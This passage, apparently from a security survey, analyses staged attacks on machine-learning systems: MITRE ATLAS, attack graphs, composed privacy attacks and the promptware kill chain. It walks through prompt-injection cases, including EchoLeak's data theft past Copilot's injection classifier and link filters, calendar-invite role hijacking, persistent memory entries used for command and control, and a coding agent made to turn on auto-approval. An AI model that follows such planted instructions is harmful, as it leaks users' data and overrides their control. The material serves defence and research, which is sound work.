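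| 5 | Execution | Run malicious code through AI artefacts or software |
| 6 | Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by security software that uses AI |
| 9 | Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| 10 | Discovery | Learn about the internal environment |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Move to other systems |
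| 12 | Collection | Gather AI artefacts and related information |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging | Tailor an attack to the target model |
| 14 | Command and Control | Communicate with compromised AI systems |
| 15 | Exfiltration | Get AI artefacts or other information out |
| 16 | Impact | Manipulate, interrupt, discredit or destroy AI systems and data |

Fourteen of these tactics correspond to one in ATT&CK. The exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Model access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to control over the physical surroundings in which a system collects its data. It includes indirect access through a product, so an attacker with an ordinary account at the mail provider already has some. Staging covers preparing an attack, such as by training a substitute model or crafting adversarial examples. Attackers can do some of this on their own computers, where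 the defender cannot see or stop it.

Both placements appear in the matrix. Defense Evasion includes getting past a malware detector, which helps an intrusion to continue. Under Lateral Movement, MITRE describes intruders who head for the places where a company stores and trains its models, and Exfiltration includes the theft of AI artefacts. Poisoning appears in the descriptions of both AI Attack Staging and Persistence, since an intruder can also leave poisoned training data behind to keep a foothold. MITRE lists some techniques under several tactics, including one under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement.

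Unlike Nguyen's stages, the columns are not a sequence that an attacker has to complete. Staging is the thirteenth column, after Initial Access (the third) and Collection. This order fits an intruder who steals information about an internal model and then prepares an attack on it. But someone who wants to e-mail an altered PDF has to prepare the file before gaining any access, so Staging comes before Initial Access.

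The arrangement may have changed since July. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) lists the ATLAS tactics with "AI Attack Adaptation" in third place, before Initial Access, and without AI Attack Staging. This suggests that MITRE has renamed the tactic and moved it earlier in the order. The catalogue changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that it now has monthly releases and that one recent project with industry contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Users can also filter techniques by maturity ("Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized").

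ATLAS does not cover a whole intrusion, so defenders usually combine it with ATT&CK. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends this combination to red teams, which imitate attackers to test a system. A team might poison documents that an AI agent will read, use them to escalate the agent's actions, and have it misuse a tool to reach a database. ATLAS covers these steps, and ATT&CK covers the password theft and removal of data that surround them.

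Links between ATLAS and ATT&CK are incomplete. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) found 33 cross-references that MITRE had published in an earlier version of ATLAS, and matched the remaining techniques by comparing the meanings of tactics. The catalogues also change separately. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe ATT&CK splitting Defense Evasion for company networks into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, and its *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics for these networks. ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic in its July release. The names of the two new tactics suggest a useful distinction for attacks on models, since an adversarial example hides one file from a classifier, while poisoning can damage the classifier for everyone.

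### Chains, matrices and attack graphs

An attack graph shows which steps in an attack make others possible. Each point is something the attacker has achieved, such as a message in an inbox or a program running on a computer, and each arrow is a step from one achievement to another. A chain shows only one order of events, while a matrix lists many alternatives but does not show whether a technique in one column makes a technique in the next possible.

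Suppose an attacker can get into a company's network in two ways: an altered PDF passes the mail classifier and the recipient opens it in an unpatched reader, or an employee gives away a password. Both routes lead to the same file server, and the attacker must then send the files out through the firewall. Either classifying the PDF correctly or patching the reader closes the PDF route, but even a perfect classifier leaves the password route open. A firewall that stops the files from leaving interrupts both routes.

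| | What it shows | What a defender can use it for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One sequence of stages | Working out what came before and after a detected step | Alternative routes |
| Matrix | Known techniques, grouped by immediate aim | Checking which techniques the existing defences cover | Which steps make others possible |
| Attack graph | Steps, what each one requires and where routes meet | Finding defences that close several routes at once | Routes that nobody has thought of |

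Graphs take more work than matrices, and they grow quickly. An attacker with three options at each of four stages has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible routes, even without loops. An analyst also has to know the network well to draw a graph, whereas a matrix is the same for everyone.

Investigators can avoid some of this work by drawing only what happened in one incident. *Blog Posts* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), a part of MITRE, describe a tool for this called Attack Flow, whose fourth version turns evidence from an incident into connected flows. Such a flow explains a past attack well but does not show whether the attacker could have taken another route.

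### Attacks that strengthen other attacks

An arrow in an attack graph usually means that one step makes another possible, but one attack can also make another more effective. For example, Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers who first cloned a face-recognition model could reconstruct 40 faces from its training data about six hours faster, because they could work on their own copy.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such combinations systematically in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*. In their terms, a support attack helps the primary attack, which is the one the attacker mainly wants to carry out. They combined adversarial examples with three attacks on privacy. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training set. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to learn a trait of a record that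 is unrelated to the model's task, such as a person's ethnicity when the model predicts eye colour. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn something about the training set as a whole, such as the proportion of men and women in it.

The support attack can help before, during or after the primary attack. Liu and colleagues tested four pairings:

- Property inference before attribute inference. The attacker has to train an attack model on example data. Knowing the make-up of the target's training set helps the attacker choose a balanced set of examples.
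- Adversarial examples during membership inference. Earlier research had found that records from the training set tend to withstand larger alterations than other records. The attacker measures how much alteration it takes to change the label, and uses that distance as an additional clue.
- Adversarial examples during property inference. The same distances also vary with the make-up of the training set, so they help to reveal it.
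- Property inference after membership inference. The attacker adjusts the result, because a record is more likely to be a member if it resembles most of the training set.

The researchers attacked image classifiers of three common designs (DenseNet121, ResNet18 and VGG19). They trained these targets on three datasets, one of faces, one of everyday objects and animals, and one of indoor and outdoor scenes. They also trained thousands of shadow models, imitations of the target that an attacker can practise on. The table shows one result for each pairing, all from ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR10, the dataset of objects and animals.

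| Primary attack | Support attack | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Property inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Membership inference | Adversarial examples | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Property inference | Adversarial examples | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Membership inference | Property inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

The two rows for membership inference start from different values because the attacker has only similar data in the first and part of the real training set in the second.

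The largest gain is also the least reliable, and much of the apparent effect may come from a weak baseline. Attribute inference alone scored exactly 50% in three of the nine combinations of design and dataset, and its other scores in those cases match those of an attack model that always gives the same answer. Support raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points in these three cases, but by only 1.6 to 8.3 points in the other six, where the unaided attack already worked. The unaided results also vary between experiments. For VGG19, they were 66.4%, 90.5% and 91.0% on the three datasets in the main test, but 50% on all three in a later one.

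The evidence that adversarial examples can support other attacks is better. They improved property inference in all nine combinations, by 2 to 13 percentage points. Each figure is based on only 100 models, however, so a gain of 2 points means two more correct answers. For membership inference, Liu and colleagues also used a stricter test, which measures the share of training records the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other records. In one case on the scene dataset, that share rose from 0.1% to 49%. An attacker who wants to prove that a particular person's data was in a training set would care more about this figure than about average accuracy.

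Support from another attack can also make an attack less accurate. Some models were trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record. On these models, adversarial examples lowered the accuracy of property inference in six of nine tests, in one case from 89% to 61%. In all six, the noise had damaged the model so badly that it classified only 19% to 42% of test images correctly. On the face dataset, where the models still worked well, support continued to help. Adding a third attack had little effect. For example, using adversarial examples to support the property inference that supported attribute inference raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 90.1%.

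Liu and colleagues left out model stealing because it turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one. They also left out attacks during training, because these require stronger assumptions about the attacker's access. Their results therefore cannot confirm Nguyen's sequence of cloning followed by poisoning. They measured only model-level goals, but the attribute inference they tested requires white-box access, which an outsider might get by breaking into the network and stealing the model. In that case, an intrusion could support an attack on privacy.

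### Skipped, merged and repeated stages

A common objection to kill chains is that real attackers skip stages, carry out several at once or go back to earlier ones. All of this can happen in attacks on models.

Attackers can skip the cloning stage if the target uses a model that anyone can download. MITRE points out that an attacker can craft adversarial data directly if public artefacts include parts of the model in use. Attackers can also sometimes use a model without breaking in. Elzer and colleagues set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program organisations use to run language models on their own servers. Ollama does not ask for a password by default, so anyone who finds an exposed server can go straight from reconnaissance to using the model.

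The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses between 29 June and 20 September 2026. Most were automated attempts to find servers and list the models on them, although some visitors tried to run cryptocurrency-mining programs or inject prompts. The median address sent two or three requests, depending on the type of decoy. This is consistent with many attempts ending at an early stage, but one attacker can use many addresses, and the decoys had no real model or files that would have let an attacker go further.

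Intrusion stages merge when a single input carries out more than one of them. An email that poisons a mail filter is both the delivery and the installation, because the filter learns from the messages it receives. In prompt injection, the text delivered to the model also makes it misbehave, and researchers have proposed a separate "promptware" kill chain for such attacks. When these stages merge, a defender who expects to catch the attacker between delivery and installation may have no time to do so.

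In Nguyen's experiment, Bob repeatedly probes the target and corrects his model. Similarly, an intruder who moves to a new server has to learn about it and may find another model there.

Attackers do not always follow the stages of an intrusion in order, but some steps depend on others. An attacker cannot clone a model by querying it without first seeing some of its outputs, and cannot send out files they have not reached. Nguyen describes how analysts use such dependencies when they find malware on a computer. They work backwards to find which weakness it exploited and how it arrived, and forwards to predict what the attacker will do with it. This works even if the attacker skipped a stage, as long as the analysts do not assume that a stage took place when they have no evidence of it.

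An attacker who skips a stage also avoids that stage's defences. Query limits, for example, make a mail classifier harder to clone, but they do nothing against an attacker who finds the same model in a public repository.

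## Staged attacks through language-model applications

A language model with tools reads text from strangers and has permission to act, so it can carry out an attack, whereas a mail classifier can only stop one or let it through. An assistant in a mail program might search the mailbox, open shared documents and send replies on an employee's behalf. An attacker who gets an instruction into one incoming message may not need an exploit, a backdoor or a password, since the assistant already has the access these would provide.

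The assistant can also obstruct the attack, since its training may lead it to ignore the instruction. A company may also use a second model to screen what the assistant reads. Vendors intend their models to trust some text more than other text. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the vendors' published rules as a ranking, with the provider's own instructions near the top and the user's message in the middle. Web pages, retrieved documents and tool output have no authority.

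However, training only makes a model more likely to respect this ranking. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, point out that the model's architecture does not separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

### The seven stages of promptware

Schneier and colleagues use "promptware" for malicious instructions that exploit an application's language model, and they divide an attack into seven stages.

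1. Initial access. The attacker's instructions enter the text that the model processes. The attacker can type them in directly or plant them in a web page, e-mail or document that the application will retrieve. Images and audio files can carry them too.
2. Privilege escalation. The attacker gets the model to do things it would normally refuse, for example by persuading it to adopt a persona that ignores its rules. The researchers equate this stage with jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's safety training.
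3. Reconnaissance. The model reveals which data, services and abilities it has, and the attack uses this information to continue.
4. Persistence. The instructions stay somewhere the model will read them again. Text in a mailbox or calendar works only when the application happens to retrieve it, while an entry in an assistant's long-term memory enters every new conversation. Neither changes the model's parameters, unlike the poisoning of training data.
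5. Command and control. The application keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls.
6. Lateral movement. The attack reaches other users, programs or devices. It can copy itself into outgoing messages, use the assistant's permissions over other programs, or travel along a company's ordinary data flows.
7. Actions on objective. The attacker steals data, takes money, runs code or affects physical equipment.

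Hutchins and colleagues put reconnaissance first. Here it comes third, because the attacker must gain access before using the model's ability to reason about its surroundings. An attacker who already knows what a common product can do may skip this stage.

Command and control is also optional, but it depends on persistence. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated command and control of ChatGPT in October 2024. A web page planted an entry in ChatGPT's long-term memory. In each new conversation, the entry made ChatGPT fetch the next in a numbered series of web pages and follow the instruction there. The attacker could change the instructions at any time, but would lose control if the user deleted the entry. Persistence can be brief, however. In a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, it lasted a single session, during which Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's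 server.

One piece of text can carry out several stages of an attack. In a 2025 demonstration by Nassi, Cohen and Yair, the title of a calendar invitation contained instructions giving Google's assistant a supposed new role, which was to open links, after the user typed an everyday phrase such as "thank you". When the user did so, the assistant opened a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. The invitation provided initial access, the new role counts as privilege escalation, and the event stayed in the calendar, which provided persistence. The move from the calendar to Zoom was lateral movement, and the video was the objective.

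### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's mail and documents. Researchers at the security firm Aim disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could steal data by sending an e-mail, without the recipient clicking on anything. The following account comes from Damianakis and Psounis, and the assignment to stages is an interpretation.

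For initial access, the e-mail had to get past a classifier that looked for prompt injections. The attacker wrote the instructions as routine steps for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier missed them. The e-mail thus evaded a machine-learning component, as an altered PDF does when it passes a mail filter. Copilot then retrieved the message automatically.

Privilege escalation is harder to identify. The e-mail asked the reader not to mention the message, supposedly for compliance reasons. This request helped hide the attack, but it gave Copilot no new permission and did not ask for the kind of material that safety training covers.

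The attack did not need reconnaissance or command and control, because Copilot already had access to the data and the e-mail contained all the instructions. The message also remained in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again. Analysts might disagree on whether this counts as persistence, since every e-mail stays in a mailbox until someone deletes it. The theft required no lateral movement beyond Copilot's existing reach.

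To get the data out, the attacker had Copilot include an image in its answer, with the stolen data in the image's web address. A program that displays such an answer requests the image automatically, which sends the data to whoever receives the request. Microsoft had two protections against this. One removed outside links but missed a less common way of writing them. The other allowed images only from approved addresses, so the attacker sent the request through one of them.

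The attack therefore had to get past an injection classifier, a link filter and a list of approved addresses. Only the classifier was a machine-learning component. A better classifier could have stopped this e-mail, and a rule against displaying any outside images in answers could have stopped the attack even if Copilot followed the attacker's instructions.

### Jailbreaking as privilege escalation

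Schneier and colleagues compare jailbreaking to privilege escalation, the step in an ordinary intrusion where an attacker gains new permissions, for example by moving from an employee's account to an administrator's. However, a jailbroken mail assistant can open the same files as before, and the only change is that it carries out some requests it would previously have refused.

Jailbreaking a model is comparable to stealing access rights when the model's training is the only safeguard. For example, if an assistant can make payments and only its training stops it from paying strangers, jailbreaking it has much the same effect as stealing payment rights. Jailbreaking the assistant would not get around a bank's requirement that a manager approve each payment.

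Many attacks also need no jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training. A prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Making a translation tool write program code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't forbid writing code. Someone who tricks a model with no other instructions into giving forbidden advice has jailbroken it without a prompt injection. An attack can also be both.

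The promptware researchers' labels for this stage include instruction override, role-play, obfuscation and delayed use of a tool. Damianakis and Psounis treat an override as one way of building an injection, and delayed use as an instruction with a trigger. Neither technique has to involve safety training. An override often appears in the same sentence that gains initial access, so counting it separately can make one step look like two.

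An August 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, fits the usual meaning of privilege escalation better because the assistant gained a real permission. A plain instruction in a source-code comment made it turn on a setting that approved its actions automatically, which let it run code. A stricter definition of this stage would include this attack and exclude those that only change which requests the model complies with.

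### How many stages attacks have covered

The paper that proposed the promptware chain also reviews 36 prominent studies and real incidents involving production systems, recording which of the seven stages each one included. The last column is based on the resulting counts.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Share with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
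| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025–26 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% |
| All | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 61% |

The researchers report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages. Their counts add up to 22, with 7 from 2024 and 15 from 2025–26. No case covered more than five stages.

The average number of stages rose from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in 2025–26. Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, but the 2023 average is based on only three cases. The later change is small enough to depend on a few judgements. If the researchers had found a fourth stage in two more of the 2024 cases, the share of cases with a fourth stage would have been 75% that year, higher than in 2025–26.

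The definition of privilege escalation matters even more. If the escalation in every case were counted as part of initial access, each case would lose one stage, and only the nine five-stage attacks would still have four stages. This is an upper bound, because some cases probably involved a genuine jailbreak or a new permission.

The evidence that certain stages have become more common is better. Lateral movement appears in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025–26. This may reflect changes in the products more than in the attackers' skill. An attacker can move from an assistant into the browser, calendar and video-call program it controls, but has nowhere to move from a chatbot with no tools. Persistence increased less, from six of the 12 cases in 2024 to 12 of the 21 in 2025–26.

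The review also cannot show how likely an attack is to get through several stages. Successful attacks attract more attention than failed ones, and a collection of prominent cases does not record how many attacks failed.

### Demonstrations and malicious use

Researchers staged many of these attacks to show that they were possible. Schneier and colleagues follow two through the chain, the calendar invitation and a self-copying e-mail that spread between mail assistants. Nassi, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the studies of both attacks. Neither attack included reconnaissance or command and control, two of the seven stages, so "end-to-end" here means only that the attack reached an objective.

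Damianakis and Psounis list thirteen incidents disclosed between August 2024 and April 2026, and security researchers disclosed all of them. Four come from 2026:

- In February, a web page imitated the internal markers of OpenClaw, an AI agent, to forge a message from the user. The agent ran a script from the page, which then planted lasting instructions.
- Also in February, researchers hid instructions in a report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a developer opened a workspace from the report, GitHub Copilot read them and leaked an access token, which works like a password.
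- In March, a link to the claude.ai chat service carried extra instructions that the user could not see in the message box but sent along with the message.
- In April, researchers planted instructions in comments and titles that three coding agents read. The version for GitHub's agent got past three defences and stole its token.

Researchers disclosed these flaws in real products, but that doesn't show that criminals used the same route. Some attackers have made money. In November 2024, the 482nd attempt in a public contest won about $47,000 from Freysa, an AI agent that guarded the prize. In early 2025, an attacker took roughly $105,000 in cryptocurrency from AiXBT, a trading agent. That attacker first gained access to the agent's control panel and gave it commands from there, so a filter for prompt injections in web pages or e-mails would not have stopped the attack.

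Attackers plant instructions on ordinary websites. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. They also cite a Google measurement that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither figure measures how many assistants followed the instructions.

### Comparison with malware

Schneier and colleagues liken promptware campaigns to Stuxnet, which caused physical damage in Iran, and NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world. The comparison gives defenders a reason to look beyond the first injection, since researchers have shown that promptware, like malware, can persist, spread and fetch new instructions. For example, the self-copying e-mail made a mail assistant include private data and the attacker's instructions in new messages, and the recipients' assistants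 could then do the same.

But an attacker's text works only if the model follows it, while a malicious program runs as written if the computer can execute it. The calendar attack required the assistant to retrieve the event, which was not certain, and a model can respond differently to the same text. A promptware campaign that needs many such responses may fail at a step where a program would continue.

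Many of the more serious attacks use the language model to gain entry and then rely on ordinary malware. Only two of the 36 cases sustained command and control through prompts alone. In others, including attacks on Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin, the injected text made the agent run code that installed a conventional backdoor. Hutchins and colleagues' later stages describe what happens after that point. Antivirus software and firewalls then become useful again, because they have a program to detect and a connection to block.

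Another difference is that the right patch stops an exploit against a PDF reader, whereas Schneier and colleagues maintain that nobody can fix prompt injection itself in current language models. Vendors can close particular routes, such as EchoLeak's image link. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have publicly described prompt injection as something to contain rather than solve.

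Defenders should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and try to interrupt the later stages. The promptware researchers found that much more work has gone into preventing entry and jailbreaking than into stopping what follows. They found only three types of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance, though attackers often skip reconnaissance, so that gap matters less than it appears to. They also found that methods that reliably prevent a stage, instead of just making it less likely, tend to restrict what the application can do.

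### Classifying the text instead of the attack

PIAtlas, a classification that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, instead covers only how an attacker builds the injected text. It leaves out how the text arrives, what the attacker wants and what stage the attack has reached. Each of its six classes corresponds to one thing an attacker can change while making the same request.

Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets and used a language model to label 8,663 of them. The table compares templates from thirteen benchmarks with a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated mail assistant and could adapt to its defences. One text can belong to several classes.

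| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, such as by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, such as by imitating a system message | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text, such as by encoding it | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as by claiming to be a manager | 29% | 67% |
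| Scenario framing | The situation, such as by describing a fictional world | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer, such as by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

A filter that does well on the benchmarks may therefore have been tested on few of the disguised texts that attackers prefer when they face a defence. But the comparison relies on one competition, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another competition achieved their aim, so the percentages show what people tried rather than what worked best. The class labels are fairly reliable. The first author, who was the only human annotator, labelled 300 texts without seeing the model's answers and agreed with 97.7% of its yes-or-no decisions. Correcting for the model's errors lowers obfuscation in the competition to 63% and social engineering to 59%, but the pattern remains.

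PIAtlas classifies EchoLeak's e-mail as instruction manipulation with some social engineering. This classification describes what the injection classifier missed, but it doesn't cover the automatic retrieval and approved route for images that allowed the attack to steal data. None of the thirteen incidents needed more than three classes, and one attack on Perplexity's browser used only a plain instruction hidden behind a Reddit spoiler tag. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that much of the ingenuity in these incidents is in the delivery.

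The PIAtlas paper reports little overlap between its scheme and the promptware chain. It classes reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement as parts of the life cycle, and data theft and code execution as attacker goals, all of which PIAtlas excludes. Most of the overlap is in the methods listed under privilege escalation. A tester can use PIAtlas to choose a varied set of texts for testing a filter, and the promptware chain to work out what an attacker could do if one got through.

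### How the objective sets the conditions

After an injection, an attacker can pursue only the objectives that the assistant's permissions allow. In 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, identified three conditions for data theft. The assistant must read untrusted content, have access to private data and be able to communicate externally. If any condition is missing, an attacker cannot steal data through the assistant, even if the model follows every injected instruction.

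EchoLeak met all three conditions. Copilot read an outsider's e-mail, had access to company data and could produce an answer that triggered a request to an outside server. If Microsoft had blocked all such requests, the same e-mail might still have distorted Copilot's answer, but the data would not have leaked.

Each condition can be difficult to remove. Attackers have sent data out through links that a user clicks, a series of images that each stand for one letter, and an upload service that the assistant's vendor had approved. Untrusted content can also arrive indirectly. In one demonstration, a customer's support ticket passed automatically into a company's internal task list. A programmer asked a coding assistant only for a summary of open tasks, but the assistant, which was set to act without asking permission, read the ticket, searched for passwords and similar secrets, and sent them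 to the attacker. Removing access to private data is the simplest measure, but a mail assistant needs that access to be useful.

Willison's conditions apply to data theft. The next table lists what some other objectives require, assuming the attacker's text reaches the model and the model follows it.

| Objective | What the assistant must be able to do | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Steal data | Read the data and send something out | Closing every outward channel |
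| Take money | Make payments | Separate approval of each payment |
| Destroy files or halt a service | Delete or change things | Read-only access |
| Watch the user | Start a video call | No control over other programs |
| Mislead the user | Answer questions | Checking the answer against another source |

Closing every outward channel prevents attackers from stealing a company's files through the assistant, but not from deleting them. Requiring a person's approval can protect against both, though less reliably, because people sometimes approve requests without reading them. An attacker who wants to mislead an employee does not need the assistant to have tools, since it can give a false answer without them.

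## Which attacks are worth using for which objective

An attacker who wants a company's files can alter a malicious PDF until the mail classifier passes it, collect an employee's password through a fake login page, or bribe someone who has access. Any of these could work, so the attacker has to compare the money and effort each requires, its chance of success and the risk of getting caught. An attack on a model is worth using only if it compares well with the alternatives.

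### The attacker's choice

A simple rule is that attackers prefer the route with the best expected gain after effort and risk of exposure. For a route *r*,

$$\text{value}(r) = p_r G - C_r - q_r L.$$

*G* is the objective's value to the attacker, and *p* is the probability that the route reaches it. *C* is the money and time the attempt takes, *q* is the probability of exposure, and *L* is what the attacker would lose through exposure.

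Suppose the files are worth $50,000 and every route carries a 10% risk of exposure, which would cost the attacker $5,000. The figures in the table are invented.

| Route | Chance of success | Expected gain | Effort | Expected loss from exposure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered PDF, used against one company | 6% | $3,000 | $10,000 | $500 | −$7,500 |
| Altered PDF, used against ten companies (per company) | 6% | $3,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
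| Fake login page | 4% | $2,000 | $200 | $500 | $1,300 |

Against one company, the fake login page is the better choice even though it is less likely to work. If the attacker can use the same preparation against several equally valuable companies, the altered PDF becomes the better choice once there are nine. However, reuse makes an attack easier to recognise. In March 2009, the Lockheed Martin team stopped an e-mail with a previously unknown exploit because the attacker had reused an internet address and a backdoor.

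*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes security in similar economic terms. Any attacker with enough resources can succeed, so the purpose of a defence is to raise the attacker's costs. The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable shared pattern, rather than computing an adversarial example.

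Presenting *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* at a conference, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) said more simply that a real attacker opts for the cheaper strategy. This rule agrees with the formula when the routes are about equally likely to work and equally risky. Otherwise the cheapest route may be a poor choice, for example if a $50 attack almost never succeeds.

Few attackers calculate any of this, and they rarely know the probabilities. Many repeat whatever worked last time. The rule therefore predicts what most attackers will do over time better than it predicts what one attacker will do next. An attacker can also try several routes at once. Some may care more about embarrassing a company than about money, which changes *G* but not the comparison.

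### Objectives and the attacks that serve them

The table lists five common objectives. For each, it gives attacks on models that could help and an alternative that does not exploit a model's weaknesses.

| Objective | Useful attack on a model | Access the attack needs | Rival route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver malware | Evasion of a mail or malware classifier | The detector itself, or a similar model to practise on | Stealing a password and logging in |
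| Commit fraud | Evasion of an identity or payment check | Control over what the check receives, and a sign of whether it passed | Persuading an employee to make a payment |
| Copy a product | Extraction | Many queries with informative answers | Building a competing product, or stealing the files |
| Learn private data | Membership inference or reconstruction of training records | Queries, usually with confidence scores, and sometimes the parameters | Breaking into the database |
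| Disrupt a service | Poisoning, or inputs that slow the model down | A way into the training data, or permission to send inputs | Flooding the service with traffic |

Whether an attack is worth using often depends on the access it requires. For example, a spammer can poison a filter that learns from incoming messages just by sending it mail. Someone who wants to poison a hospital's diagnostic model may first have to break into the hospital's network, where they could also reach the patient records.

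Attackers can also get past a filter by sending mail through a trusted service. The security company Guardio traced a phishing campaign in which attackers sent e-mails through Google telling owners of Facebook business accounts that they had violated a policy. The attackers did not need to disguise the sender, because the e-mails came from Google. Guardio, which sells protection against such attacks, counted about 30,000 victims. The attackers left a Vietnamese name in a PDF, which helped Guardio trace the operation.

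### Why optimised attacks are rarely the easiest route

An optimised attack uses an algorithm to search for the alteration that makes a model most likely to err. If the attacker knows the model's parameters, the algorithm can use the gradient, which shows how much a small change to each input value would increase the model's error. The fast gradient sign method, one of the best-known attacks, computes

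$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

*J* measures the error of a model with parameters θ on input *x* with true label *y*. The method moves every input value by ε in whichever direction increases the error. This extends the earlier example of a model that adds up weighted inputs, using the gradient in place of the weights.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and Apruzzese and colleagues both doubt that real attackers have much use for such methods. Their combined argument has five premises:

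1. Attackers want a result in the world, and a wrong output is useful to them only if it helps to bring that result about.
2. Attackers can usually change an input as much as they like, so long as it still does its job.
3. A model is one obstacle among several, and the attacker has to get past all of them.
4. Optimising an input takes access, skill and time.
5. Simpler methods can reach the same objective.

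An attacker who compares routes to a goal will therefore rarely choose an optimised attack. Gilmer and colleagues provide most of the support for premises 1 and 2, and Apruzzese and colleagues provide most of the support for the remaining premises.

#### Freedom to change the input

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed research on defences against small alterations and found that nearly all of it used the same task, in which the attacker receives a random example and may change it only within a perturbation budget. They then looked for real situations and sorted them by what an attacker has to preserve.

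| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| A payload | Sending spam that still advertises a product, or malware that still runs |
| The appearance of a genuine input | Getting a banned person past cameras while guards look on |
| The content of a particular original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
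| An appearance nobody can tell from the original | None found |

People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there may be no original to compare it with. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly reports that attackers have other methods besides generating adversarial examples.

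A small experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows how much this freedom matters. They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that had withstood many attempts to break it within its perturbation budget. Changing only the background of each image, which left the digit readable, reduced the model's robust accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six queries and with no knowledge of the model. Digits are much simpler than most inputs, but the result clearly shows that a model can resist small changes and still fail against a crude one.

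#### Simpler ways to reach the objective

The best-known example in this literature is a stop sign with small changes that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Both methods work from every angle and in any light, and require no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers already have to deal with missing signs.

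A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets might alter a licence plate so that a camera misreads it, but a person can review the photograph, and a driver wrongly ticketed can contest the ticket. A retractable cover or simulated mud hides the plate from human reviewers too. Similarly, a cheque that fools only a bank's handwriting model fails once a teller compares the image with the payment, whereas an ordinary forgery may fool both the model and the teller.

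An attacker can even submit unaltered inputs and wait for the model to make a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If a classifier misses 1% of malicious files, an attacker who submits 100 different ones will get one through on average. An attacker who has many files and loses nothing from failed attempts may not need a better attack.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, partly disagreed, arguing that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. An optimised attack can produce errors on demand, while waiting for a natural mistake gives the attacker little control over which file gets through. This objection is strongest when the attacker must deliver one particular file and has only one chance.

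#### Several obstacles and little feedback

Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's anti-spam system. One looks for bots and automated scripts, which blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time. Another checks whether an account is genuine or stolen. A third looks for unusual behaviour, such as very fast posting. The last layer uses classifiers to check the content for things such as nudity or hate speech.

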